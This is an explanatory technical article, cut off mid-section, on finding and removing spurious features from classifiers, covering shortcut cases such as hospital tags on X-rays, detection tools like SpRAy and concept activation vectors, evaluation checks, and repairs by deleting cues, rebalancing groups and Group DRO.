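# Removing spurious features from classifiers: explanation penalties, concept editing and feature ablation

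## What a spurious feature is and where a repair can act

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into categories using a rule learned from labelled examples. Any property of the input that helps predict the labels during training can become part of that rule. A spurious feature is a property that predicts the label in the training data but that the developers do not want the classifier to use. An intended feature is a property they do want it to use. Researchers have tried to remove spurious features by changing the training data, changing the quantity that training minimises, restricting the design of the network, and editing the network after training.

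In a well-documented case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), and tested them on X-rays from a third, in Indiana. Pneumonia was labeled in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai films but only 1.2% of the NIH films, so a film's origin was a strong hint about the diagnosis. The networks were scored by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive film receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking films by hospital system alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The network trained on both systems reached 0.931 on new films from those systems but only 0.815 in Indiana. It also did worse within each system (0.805 at Mount Sinai, 0.733 at NIH), probably because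 telling the systems apart doesn't help when all the films come from one system.

Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to name the hospital each film came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH films. Heatmaps of the image regions behind its answers highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the film to mark left and right. Retellings of the case often wrongly attribute those heatmaps to the pneumonia classifier. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) provides direct evidence about a diagnostic model. They swapped the left-right markers between a COVID-positive and a COVID-negative film, and the predicted odds of disease moved with the marker, by more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

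### "Spurious" is a judgement about purpose

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if two quantities move together without one causing the other, either by chance or because a third drives both. In *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined 287 machine learning papers and found that only 12 (4%) used a causal definition. More often, papers called a correlation spurious because it fails to generalise to new data (44%), is irrelevant to the task (36%), does social or medical harm (28%), or is one that a person would not use (18%). Some papers gave several of these reasons.

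None of these criteria works as a purely statistical test. Doctors treat a collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, with a chest tube, and Zech and colleagues point out that a classifier could learn to detect the tube. They add that models which exploit common medical practice in this way may generalise well and still have little clinical use. In an emergency department, where patients do not have their tubes yet, such a classifier would miss the people it is meant to find. Causation does not separate the two features either, since the visible collapse and the tube are both consequences of the disease. The tube is spurious because the hospital wants to find untreated patients, but it would be the intended feature for an archivist sorting old X-rays by treatment.

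*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) acknowledges that which solution counts as intended is "in the eye of the beholder". *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) draws the practical conclusion that a signal can be unintended however well it predicts the label, so a method that can recognise unintended signals only by their weaker correlation with the label uses the wrong criterion.

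### What an average hides

A classifier can rely on a tag and still look accurate. Suppose a test set has 1,000 scans, half from patients with pneumonia, and the tag appears on most of the pneumonia scans and few of the others.

| Group (invented figures) | Scans | Accuracy | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, tag | 450 | 98% | 441 |
| Healthy, no tag | 450 | 98% | 441 |
| Pneumonia, no tag | 50 | 30% | 15 |
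| Healthy, tag | 50 | 30% | 15 |

The classifier gets 912 scans right, an average accuracy of 91.2%. Its balanced accuracy, taken here as the mean of the four group accuracies, is 64%. Its worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of label and spurious feature it handles worst, is 30%. This is worse than random guessing, so the tag is misleading the classifier on these scans. Someone who ignored the lungs and read only the tag would score 90% on average, barely less than the classifier. A classifier that used only the lungs and got 88% in every group would have a lower average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy would be 58 points higher.

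Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) report real examples of this pattern in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. Their Waterbirds dataset pastes photographs of birds onto backgrounds of land or water, with the background usually matching the bird. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Standard training, which minimises average loss without any correction, gave 97.3% average accuracy on test images and 60.0% on the worst group. On a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to classify hair colour and the spurious feature was gender, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks classified at least 99.9% of the worst group correctly in training, so they had fitted the exceptions without learning anything from them that carried over to new images.

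Worst-group accuracy has its own weaknesses. Someone has to identify and label the spurious feature before the groups can be defined, and accuracy estimates for small groups are noisy. With 50 scans, an observed accuracy of 30% has a margin of error of about 13 points.

### Why the labels cannot settle it

The Waterbirds training set contains at least a few images in which the bird and the background point to different labels. Labelled examples in which the intended and spurious features conflict in this way are called disambiguating data. An ambiguous training set has no such examples, so both features predict the label equally well throughout. DeGrave and colleagues found nearly this situation in published work on COVID-19, where developers had taken all their positive X-rays from one source and all their negative X-rays from another. Any systematic difference between the sources therefore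 matched the diagnosis perfectly.

The consequence takes only a few lines to derive. Let *c* be a rule that classifies scans by the lungs and *t* a rule that classifies them by the tag. Training minimises the average loss

L(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where xᵢ is a scan, yᵢ its label, and ℓ a penalty for the mismatch between prediction and label. This quantity depends on a rule only through its outputs on the training scans. In an ambiguous set c(xᵢ) = t(xᵢ) = yᵢ for every i, so L(c) = L(t), whichever penalty one chooses. A held-out test set from the same source gives the same tie, and so does ten times as much data from that source. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, state the point for rules that are merely close to optimal. They collect every function with loss below a small ε on the source data and observe that any two members make nearly identical predictions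 there, so nothing in that data favours one over the other.

Training still returns only one rule when several fit the data equally well. A penalty on large weights, for example, can break the tie by favouring whichever rule smaller weights can express, whether or not the developers wanted it. In *Right for the Right Reasons*, Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) tested this with five-by-five colour images in which two rules were equally valid, one about the four corner pixels and one about three pixels in the top row. Their network learned the corner rule every time they restarted training. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports a similarly stable order among cues, with networks using colour rather than orientation across different designs and starting weights. It attributes this order to the simplicity of the function each cue requires.

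D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, found more variation between networks. Networks that differed only in arbitrary choices such as the random seed did equally well on ordinary test data but behaved differently on tests of specific behaviours. The two results are compatible if one cue is much simpler than the others in the first kind of experiment and the cues are more evenly matched in the second. Neither result gives a developer any reason to expect that a network will learn the intended rule.

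D'Amour and colleagues separate this tie from a harder situation, in which using the spurious feature improves accuracy on the labels. Their example is a skin-lesion classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors draw around lesions they suspect. The doctor may have known things that the photograph does not show, so the most accurate predictor on such data has to use the ink. The pooled pneumonia films seem to be a similar case, because the hospital carries information about prevalence that the lungs alone may not supply. A classifier can switch to the intended feature without losing accuracy on the original data if the two features tie, but if the spurious feature adds information, removing it will lower the ordinary test score. A developer who selects models by that score will then reject the repaired classifier.

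### Where the missing information can come from

If the labels fit more than one rule, choosing between them takes more information. One source is new labelled data, sometimes only a few examples. Lee and colleagues train a network with several output heads that all fit the training labels but make predictions as independent of each other as possible on unlabelled images from the new setting. If the training images show cows on grass and camels on sand, one head may classify by animal and another by background, and the label of a single cow in a desert shows which head to keep. In experiments where the spurious feature matched the label completely, their method with 4 new labels beat two fine-tuning methods that had 128. But the method needs images such as cows in deserts, and Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) note in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that collecting diverse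 data may be impractical in fields such as healthcare.

An annotation mask needs no new images. It marks the input elements in each training example that should not matter, such as the pixels of the tag. When Ross and colleagues masked the corners in their toy images, the network switched to the top-row rule. This took about 1,000 masked examples (5% of the data), or as few as 50 when every training batch included masked examples. Drawing masks by hand is slow, though Heo and colleagues point out that software can produce them when the irrelevant element is easy to recognise. Masking also requires the feature to have a specific location. In the NIH films, an average of 36 out of 49 image regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so masking the token would have left nearly all of that signal in place.

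When a spurious feature has no specific location in the input, a person can name a concept and give examples of it, or inspect the features inside the trained network and judge which ones the classifier should not use. Marks and colleagues used inspection on a classifier that distinguished nurses from professors by their biographies. Inspection doesn't require the person to suspect a particular problem beforehand, as naming a concept does, but the person must be able to understand the network's internal features.

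What information is available largely determines where a repair can act.

| Where the repair acts | What it changes | What someone has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The examples in training, or their weight | Labelled examples in which the features disagree, or a way to make them |
| Loss | The quantity that training minimises | Annotation masks |
| Architecture | The rules that the network can express | A known irrelevant property that a design can exclude, or a list of permitted concepts |
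| Trained activations | The network's internal values after training | Examples that define a concept, or a verdict on individual internal features |

Geirhos and colleagues give a small example of an architectural repair. They trained a network to tell stars from moons in images where position also predicted the shape, and it learned to use position. A convolutional network, which applies the same filters everywhere in the image, could not have taken that shortcut. Few spurious features are so easy to rule out by changing the architecture. Geirhos and colleagues note that the optimisation procedure also influences which rule a network learns, but its interaction with architecture is poorly understood, so it is hard to use against a particular feature.

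Deleting a feature from the inputs may leave proxies behind. Geirhos and colleagues describe an Amazon hiring tool that had learned to favour men. Removing applicants' names would not have helped, because the model could infer gender from the names of women's colleges. Balancing the data instead stops the feature from predicting the label. When Zech and colleagues resampled their chest X-rays so that pneumonia was equally common in both hospital systems, the AUC was 0.739 on X-rays from those systems and 0.732 on those from Indiana. When prevalence was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC was 0.899 on X-rays from those systems and 0.641 on those from Indiana.

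### Tools for looking inside a classifier

Repairs to the loss or to the activations need a way to measure what a network responds to. The input gradient is the derivative of the classifier's output with respect to each element of the input. For an image, it is the rate at which the predicted probability changes as a given pixel gets brighter. It takes little compute, and training can penalise it directly, but it only describes how the network behaves very close to one input. Ross and colleagues add that it can be too small to be informative when the input is far from the boundary between two classes.

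An activation is the number that an internal unit of the network produces for a given input, so a layer of m units turns each scan into a point in m-dimensional space. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on these points to find a flat boundary between, for example, scans with a tag and scans without one. If the probe succeeds, the layer contains information about the tag, but the diagnosis may not depend on that information. Similarly, a network's ability to identify the hospital does not prove that a pneumonia classifier uses that information.

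Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, get closer to use. They train a probe to separate examples of a concept from random examples and take the vector perpendicular to its boundary, which they call a concept activation vector. They then compute how fast the score for a class changes as the activations move along that vector:

S(x) = ∇h(a(x)) · v,

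where a(x) is the layer's activations on input x, h the class score as a function of those activations, and v the vector. A positive value means that a small step towards the concept raises the score. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates the idea with a network that scores images for "doctor", where one can ask whether the concept "woman" affected the score. Some of the concepts that Kim and colleagues tested came from only 30 pictures. Since even a random set of pictures yields some vector, they repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with fresh random examples, and discard concepts whose results are not consistent.

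Ablation means setting an activation or another component of the network to zero or to its average value, then letting the rest of the network run as usual. The resulting change in the output measures how much the network relied on that component for that input. Ablation makes the full change and measures its effect, whereas a gradient only estimates the effect of a tiny change. Ablating the component permanently can also serve as the repair, but this removes any intended information the component carried.

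## Finding the feature and measuring reliance on it

A developer who suspects that a classifier uses a spurious feature, but does not know which one, can search for it in four steps:

1. Explain many predictions, for example with heatmaps of the pixels that contributed to each one.
2. Group the explanations that resemble each other.
3. Look through the groups and form a hypothesis about a cue.
4. Add the cue to inputs that lack it, remove it from inputs that have it, or swap it between two inputs, and see whether the predictions change.

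Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, did this with PASCAL VOC 2007, which has 9,963 photographs in 20 categories. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner's reactions.) They compared a deep network with an older image classifier, a Fisher vector model, and both had excellent test accuracy. On pictures of horses, the deep network's heatmaps were brightest over the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's were brightest over the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a source tag that nobody had noticed. Cutting out the tag lowered the Fisher vector model's "horse" score considerably but barely changed the deep network's. When they pasted the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector model's answer changed from "car"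 to "horse".

### Spectral Relevance Analysis

Reading heatmaps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues automated the grouping. They call their procedure Spectral Relevance Analysis, or SpRAy. It starts with a heatmap for every image of a class, computed by layer-wise relevance propagation. This technique divides the class score among the pixels by working backwards from the output. Each unit passes its relevance down to the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed:

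R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j,

where R_j is the relevance of unit j and z_ij is the contribution that unit i in the layer below made to it. If a unit with relevance 6 received contributions of 2 and 1 from two units, they get 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel values add up to the class score.

The next step is to shrink the heatmaps to a common size and link each one to the maps most similar to it. Spectral clustering then uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from these links to look for groups with many links inside them and few between them. Each completely separate group produces an eigenvalue of zero, and nearly separate groups produce values close to zero. A large gap after the first few eigenvalues therefore suggests that the maps fall into a few distinct groups. Finally, a person looks at the images and heatmaps in each group and judges whether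 the classifier is using something it shouldn't.

For the Fisher vector model's horse pictures, this gave four groups: horses with riders, hurdles and other riding equipment, source tags in portrait-format pictures, and source tags in landscape-format pictures. The tags fell into two groups because their position depended on the format. SpRAy also revealed that the deep network had learned to use the padding around aeroplane pictures. The researchers had padded the edges of photographs because the network needed square inputs, and the padding of aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue. Lapuschkin and colleagues had missed this when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 categories by hand. They confirmed it by changing the padding, which strongly affected the output.

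ImageNet has 1,000 categories, too many for anyone to inspect every cluster, so Anders, Weber and colleagues ranked the categories by how cleanly their heatmaps separated into clusters (*Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, 2020). They found features including a watermark on pictures of garbage trucks, mannequin heads in pictures of stoles, a grey border around mountain bikes, and a laptop lid rendered from the same angle in many pictures. To check the ranking, they looked for artifacts by hand in the 20 highest-scoring categories, the 20 lowest-scoring ones and 63 chosen at random. The score was reliable within the top 20 but close to useless in the rest, where they still occasionally found artifacts.

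A distinct cluster does not always indicate a spurious feature. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct of 32 clusters showed good examples of the class, and the third showed bare male torsos. The torso cluster stood out best when Anders and colleagues grouped explanations from an intermediate layer of the network. For the laptop and mountain bike pictures, where the artifact was a simple pattern, grouping pixel heatmaps worked best.

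Skin cancer data has a spurious feature like the one in the previous section's pneumonia example. In the ISIC 2019 collection of skin lesion photographs, colourful band-aids appear only in the largest class, a benign kind of mole. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (2025) reports that about half of the benign ISIC images contain them. A network that takes a band-aid as a sign of a harmless mole could miss a cancer. Researchers already knew about the band-aids when Anders and colleagues studied them, so clustering did not discover them, but Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2023) showed in *Reveal to Revise* that SpRAy places the band-aid images in an isolated cluster. They also visualised which parts of the images mattered to individual internal concepts, and found that their networks used rulers and skin markings.

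In the same study, SpRAy missed a spurious feature. Radiologists put a lead "L" on hand X-rays to mark the side of the body. Because the dataset scales all hands to a similar size, the letter looks larger next to a small child's hand, and a network trained to estimate bone age had learned to use its relative size. Pahde and colleagues saw this in the concept visualisations but found no matching SpRAy cluster. A cue that varies gradually across the whole dataset may not produce an unusual cluster.

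Cues that appear in only some images can also go undetected. Anders and colleagues coloured 20% of the examples of one handwritten digit and trained a network on the altered dataset, then repeated this for each of the ten digits. SpRAy revealed the colour cue in most of the ten cases. For the digit 8, the network often mistook other digits for an 8 when they were coloured, but SpRAy's clusters showed nothing unusual.

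Spurious features are hard to find partly because they usually appear together with the intended ones. Anders and colleagues demonstrated this with a small grey patch and a method that looks for outliers in a network's activations. When they put the patch on images from other classes and relabelled them "airplane", the method detected every one, with an AUC of 1.0. When they put it on a quarter of the genuine airplane images, the AUC was barely above 0.5, because those images still looked like airplanes and so didn't stand out as outliers.

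### Testing a suspected cue

A cluster of heatmaps that highlight a watermark suggests that the classifier uses the watermark, but doesn't show how much its answers depend on it. Anders and colleagues pasted several of the ImageNet artifacts onto all their validation images. A jigsaw cutting pattern severely reduced the network's accuracy, but the garbage truck watermark made little difference, even though it had formed a clear cluster.

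Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc explanations may be ineffective for detecting unknown spurious correlation*, turned this kind of test into a number. Their spurious score for a cue c and a class j is

S(c, j) = P[ f(x with c) = j | f(x) ≠ j ],

where x is an input without the cue and f(x) is the predicted class. Suppose a network assigns 100 X-rays to classes other than "pre-puberty". If adding a hospital tag moves 90 of them into "pre-puberty", the score is 0.9.

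Adding a cue tests whether it can override the other evidence, while removing it tests whether the network can classify correctly without it. A network that identifies horses by both the animal and a tag may still recognise a horse without the tag, yet call a tagged car a horse. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes an experiment that uses both tests. It puts a coloured square on anywhere from 0% to 100% of the dog pictures in a training set, in 17 steps, and trains a new network each time. It then measures accuracy on dogs without the square and on ships with it. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) applies the same approach to text, planting actors' names in film reviews and confirming that a language model uses them to predict the label.

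Editing an image to test a classifier's reliance on a feature can also alter other information the classifier uses. When Pahde and colleagues pasted band-aids onto all their skin photographs, one network's accuracy fell from 80.1% to 71.5%, but they point out that a pasted band-aid can cover part of the lesion. A comparison edit, such as the random patches of equal size that DeGrave and colleagues swapped between X-rays, helps separate reliance on the feature from the effect of the edit itself. Cues such as image sharpness or a hospital's imaging style are even harder to test because there is no single patch to cut out.

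### Can explanations reveal a cue nobody suspects?

In the horse example, the tag was easy to see in the right heatmap. Adebayo and colleagues asked whether explanations would also help an engineer who receives a finished network and doesn't know what might be wrong with it. They used X-rays of hands (to estimate bone age), X-rays of knees (to grade arthritis) and photographs of ten dog breeds. To get networks for which they knew the right answer, they planted an artifact in one class of each dataset: a text tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. They counted a network as contaminated if its spurious score was above 0.85, and as clean if it scored below 0.1 for every artifact and class.

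They tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution produces heatmaps, and they tried four gradient-based versions. Concept activation uses the concept vectors from the previous section, so the user has to supply the concepts. Training-point ranking lists the training examples that most affected the network's result on a given test image.

They measured how similar two heatmaps look on a scale where 1 means identical, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across the four versions on the bone-age task.

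| Measure | What it compares | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | A contaminated network's map of an image with the artifact, and an ideal map that highlights only the artifact | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Contaminated and clean networks' maps of images without the artifact | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Contaminated and clean networks' maps of images with the artifact | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

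The heatmaps highlighted the tag when the image contained one, but largely failed to highlight the blur in images that had it. The false alarms are more troubling, because clean networks' maps of tagged images also resembled the ideal map for a contaminated network, with similarities of 0.46 to 0.61 for bone age and 0.73 to 0.81 for dogs. An engineer who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the network uses it. Guided backpropagation, the heatmap method that highlighted the tag most strongly, was also among the most prone to false alarms.

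Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the heatmaps do not reveal an artifact to someone who only has images without it. The cause-for-concern scores support this less strongly than they may seem to. Three of the four versions scored below 0.4 for the tag, which is weak similarity on the study's scale, so the contaminated networks' maps did look different from those of clean networks. But an engineer normally has no clean network for comparison, and couldn't tell from a difference in the maps alone that a tag caused it.

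Concept activation gave fewer false alarms. When the researchers supplied the spurious features as concepts, it detected reliance on the tag and the stripes but detected reliance on the blur poorly. When they supplied only medically relevant concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of contaminated and clean networks were statistically indistinguishable. Automatic image segmentation, which could in principle supply the concepts, isolated the tag in only 25% of the images tested and was ineffective for stripes and blur.

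Training-point ranking worked if the user started from an image with the artifact, because the top-ranked training images then tended to contain it too. But those images were also more likely to belong to the correct class. A common quality measure for such rankings counts how many do, so it would have given the contaminated network a higher score.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. Participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, and only some were warned that it might use a spurious signal. Those who weren't warned gave the contaminated network a median rating of 4 when they saw only its predictions and 3 when they saw any of the three kinds of explanation, which was not low enough to count as rejection. Among those who were warned, only participants using concept activation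 rejected the network, with a median of 2.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, reached a more favourable conclusion using a classifier instead of a person to judge the explanations. For each planted artifact (a square, a stripe or random noise), they trained 100 contaminated networks and 100 clean ones to recognise simple shapes. They then trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to tell which kind an explanation came from. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on explanations from the remaining 60 networks, and a score of 0.5 means the explanations contain no usable information.

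All the scores were above 0.5. On flat, two-dimensional shapes, heatmaps scored 0.72 to 0.83 and influential training examples 0.80 to 0.89. On images of three-dimensional shapes, heatmaps scored 0.99 to 1.00 and training examples 0.68 to 0.87. Concept-extraction methods scored lowest overall, at 0.57 to 0.74. Heatmaps of the three-dimensional shapes revealed a contaminated network at least 98% of the time, even when the image had no artifact and belonged to an unrelated class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those maps that would have let a person tell that the network was contaminated.

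Cardozo and colleagues also object that the earlier similarity measures are hard to interpret. In their test of known signal detection, an ideal heatmap scored 1.000 and pure noise scored 0.965. The objection is weaker for the X-ray results, because Adebayo and colleagues report similarities close to zero for pairs of random images. The scale evidently depends a good deal on the images.

The two studies are compatible because they test different things. Adebayo and colleagues tested what a person can notice in the explanations, while Cardozo and colleagues tested whether the explanations contain the information at all. The classifier had a large advantage over any engineer because it was trained on labelled explanations from 140 networks, half of which contained the same artifact it was later tested on. To use it in practice, a developer would have to know the artifact well enough to plant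 it in dozens of networks. The results do not show that a detector trained on stripes would recognise a network that uses hospital tags.

### Letting language models propose the cues

A language model can also suggest features the classifier might be using. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) applied this approach to classifiers that read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the training data, the word "never" is associated with contradiction (odds ratio 2.86). That makes "never" a candidate, but a particular classifier may not use it.

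In their procedure, a language model reads training examples without their labels and writes each suspected cue as a short program that returns true or false for a given text. A statistical test keeps the cues that predict a label, provided the association also holds in a second part of the data. The next check uses disambiguating data. If the classifier is still unusually likely to predict the label that the cue suggests, a language model rewrites texts to remove the cue while preserving their meaning, and another language model checks the rewriting. Ravuru and Srivastava then measure the change in the probability p of the suggested label y:

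Δp = p(y | edited text) − p(y | original text).

A cue counts as used if the average change is clearly negative.

They confirmed 9 of 10 cues for BERT, a widely used language classifier, but only 6 for RoBERTa, a related model trained on the same data. RoBERTa was unaffected by cues for contradiction that BERT relied on. For classifiers of positive and negative reviews, the procedure found cues that predicted the label, but the classifiers used none of them. A developer who relied only on the correlations would have tried to fix features that were doing no harm.

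If a text contains several suspected cues, the language model removes them together by default, so part of the effect measured for one cue may come from another. The procedure can also find only patterns that a short program can express, which suits words and sentence structure better than tone or topic. It used GPT-4o and Qwen3-32B, which date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may well find more.

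*Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) extended the search to sound. Its pipeline identifies the moments in a recording that explain the classifier's decisions and lists the concepts that recur in them. A person then reviews the list. In tests with and without planted correlations, the pipeline reliably found the correlations the classifiers had learned, such as laughter predicting applause.

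A shortcut in a dataset can sometimes be found without explaining the classifier. *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?* (2026), an audit of a widely used collection of fake news, trains classifiers on an article's metadata alone or on very small samples. If such a classifier does well, the dataset allows labels to be predicted without doing the intended task. The check takes little effort, but it can't show whether a classifier trained on the full data uses the shortcut, and it only covers the parts of the input that someone thought to isolate.

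### Checks before and after a repair

Once a test has confirmed that the classifier relies on the cue, the developer can use the same measurements to check whether a repair worked. This requires held-out examples in which the cue and the label vary independently, some of which the developer should set aside before starting. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, compared repairs for image classifiers under realistic shortages of data. They found that with so few examples from the rare groups, choosing between repairs or tuning their settings became unreliable. Using SpRAy to label the groups automatically didn't solve the problem, because SpRAy worked poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

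**Worst-group accuracy on balanced data** shows whether the classifier still fails when the cue and the label disagree. It does not detect reliance too weak to change the predicted class. For example, removing a tag could lower the probability of pneumonia from 0.95 to 0.60 without changing the diagnosis. It also covers only the cues that define the groups. Pahde and colleagues repaired a skin lesion network for skin markings, then band-aids, then rulers. The network's accuracy on images with pasted rulers stayed between 68% and 69% through the first two repairs and rose to 71.8% only after the ruler repair.

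**The change in prediction when only the cue changes** reveals these smaller effects, particularly if the developer records probabilities as well as final answers. If a cue raises some scores and lowers others, the changes can cancel out in the average, so their size matters as well as their direction. This test can miss copies of the cue. Replacing the metal token on an X-ray leaves other signs of which hospital took it, and a classifier that relies on those will seem repaired. A broken classifier that gives the same answer for every input also gets a perfect score on this test.

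Heatmaps can fail to show that a repair worked, so they are not a safe substitute for this test. Pahde and colleagues added a line of text to one class of skin images, then repaired a network by fine-tuning it with the text's direction added to its activations, a form of Class Artifact Compensation. When every test image contained the text, the repair raised accuracy from 30.2% to 79.4%, but the share of the heatmap's relevance that fell on the text barely changed, from 63.9% to 65.6%.

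**Predicting the cue from the classifier's outputs** can reveal copies of the cue that an edit leaves behind. The developer trains a simple model to guess, from the output scores alone, which hospital an X-ray came from or whether it had a tag. The data must be balanced within each label, because otherwise the diagnosis alone helps predict the cue. In the previous section's invented scans, 90% of pneumonia scans had a tag and 90% of healthy scans did not. Even if a perfect classifier did not use the tag, guessing "tag" for every pneumonia diagnosis and "no tag" for every healthy one would be right 90% of the time. With equal numbers of tagged and untagged scans for each diagnosis, the same strategy would be right half the time.

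Even on balanced data, being able to predict a feature from a classifier's outputs doesn't prove that the classifier relies on it. If a hospital tags scans from its sickest patients, a classifier that measures severity correctly will give tagged scans higher scores even if it ignores the tags. Failing to predict the feature is also inconclusive, because a simple model may miss a complicated pattern, and the network's inner layers may still encode the feature when the outputs don't show it.

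**The loss of intended accuracy** measures how much intended information a repair removes along with the spurious feature. The ordinary test score is a poor measure of this because it can fall even after a successful repair, and Anders and colleagues note that such a fall is hard to distinguish from general confusion. Measuring accuracy on examples where the spurious feature carries no information avoids this problem.

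The developer can compare the repaired network with one retrained on balanced data. If the retrained network scores 88% on such examples and the repaired network scores 80%, the 8-point gap reflects intended information that the repaired network is missing. It may have lacked this information even before the repair, because a network that can rely on the tag may never learn to read the lungs properly. The developer therefore also needs its score on the same examples from before the repair.

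## Retraining on balanced or cleaned data

A developer who knows what the spurious feature is can delete it from the inputs, rebalance the examples so that it no longer predicts the label, focus training on the group the classifier handles worst, or add examples in which the feature and the label disagree. None of these methods requires understanding the network's internal features, so a repair inside the model is worthwhile only if it outperforms them or works where they can't. The four methods differ mainly in the labels they require.

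### Deleting the cue

Deleting a cue requires no group labels, only a list of the forms it takes. This seems easiest in text, where words are simple to find and remove. For *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) collected 397,340 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict the occupation from everything after the first sentence, which states it. Most of the occupations have more of one gender than the other, so gender helps predict the label. Their simplest classifier, which used only the presence or absence of each word, recognised 71% of the male surgeons but 54.5% of the female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified.

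De-Arteaga and colleagues then deleted first names, gendered pronouns, and the titles Mr, Mrs and Ms, and retrained the classifiers. Overall accuracy stayed about the same. The gender gaps shrank, but some remained very large, and they still tended to favour whichever gender was already more common in the occupation. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell from 0.85 to 0.74 for the simplest classifier, from 0.86 to 0.71 for one that averages numerical representations of the words, and from 0.82 to 0.74 for a neural network. These correlations measure how closely the gaps follow the existing imbalance, not how large the gaps are.

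The edited biographies still contained proxies for gender. When De-Arteaga and colleagues trained classifiers to guess gender from them, using equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, the simplest classifier was right 65.5% of the time and the neural network 68.2%. The network relied most on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation classifier also gave these words more weight after the names and pronouns were removed. Deleting more words would help, but too many correlate with gender to delete them all. Some may also carry information the classifier is meant to use, since men and women in the same occupation may have different specialisms. Marks and colleagues took their nurse and professor biographies from this dataset.

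A network trained without the cue also doesn't learn to ignore it. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on Waterbirds pictures whose backgrounds they replaced with plain grey. Its worst-group accuracy was 95.5% on test images with grey backgrounds but only 75.2% on ordinary ones, hardly better than the 73.8% from standard training. A network trained on a balanced mixture of birds and backgrounds reached 91.9%. De-Arteaga and colleagues saw a similar effect in text. Their neural network gave much more attention to "she" in test biographies if it had trained on biographies without the word. A developer who deletes a cue from the training data should therefore delete it from every later input.

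### Rebalancing the groups

Rebalancing leaves the cue in the inputs, and it requires a label for the spurious feature on every training example, in addition to the ordinary label. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, distinguish three ways to balance classes, which apply equally to groups:

- Subsetting discards examples until every group is as small as the smallest one.
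- Upsampling keeps all the examples but draws from each group equally often.
- Upweighting multiplies the loss on examples from the smaller groups.

The smallest group in the Waterbirds training set, waterbirds on land, has 56 images, and the largest, landbirds on land, has 3,498. Subsetting would keep 56 images from each of the four groups, or 224 in total. Upweighting would keep all 4,795 images but count each waterbird on land about 62 times as heavily as each landbird on land.

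Subsetting discards 95% of these images, yet Kirichenko and colleagues list a worst-group accuracy of 89.1% for it, compared with 74.9% for standard training on the full set. They also say that drawing equally from each group of the full set does not make classifiers similarly robust. Memorisation is a likely reason. Once a network has memorised the 56 images, as the one in the first section had, their loss is close to zero, so multiplying it by 62 makes little difference.

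All three methods fail if a group is empty, as in an ambiguous training set, because there is nothing to draw or upweight.

### Optimising for the worst group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or Group DRO, is the method Sagawa and colleagues tested on Waterbirds. It replaces the average loss with the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

minimise over f: max over g of L_g(f),

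where L_g(f) is the average loss of classifier f on group g. Suppose the loss is 1.2 on the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.05 everywhere else. Those 56 images add only 0.014 to the overall average, so standard training has little reason to improve on them. Group DRO tries to reduce the 1.2.

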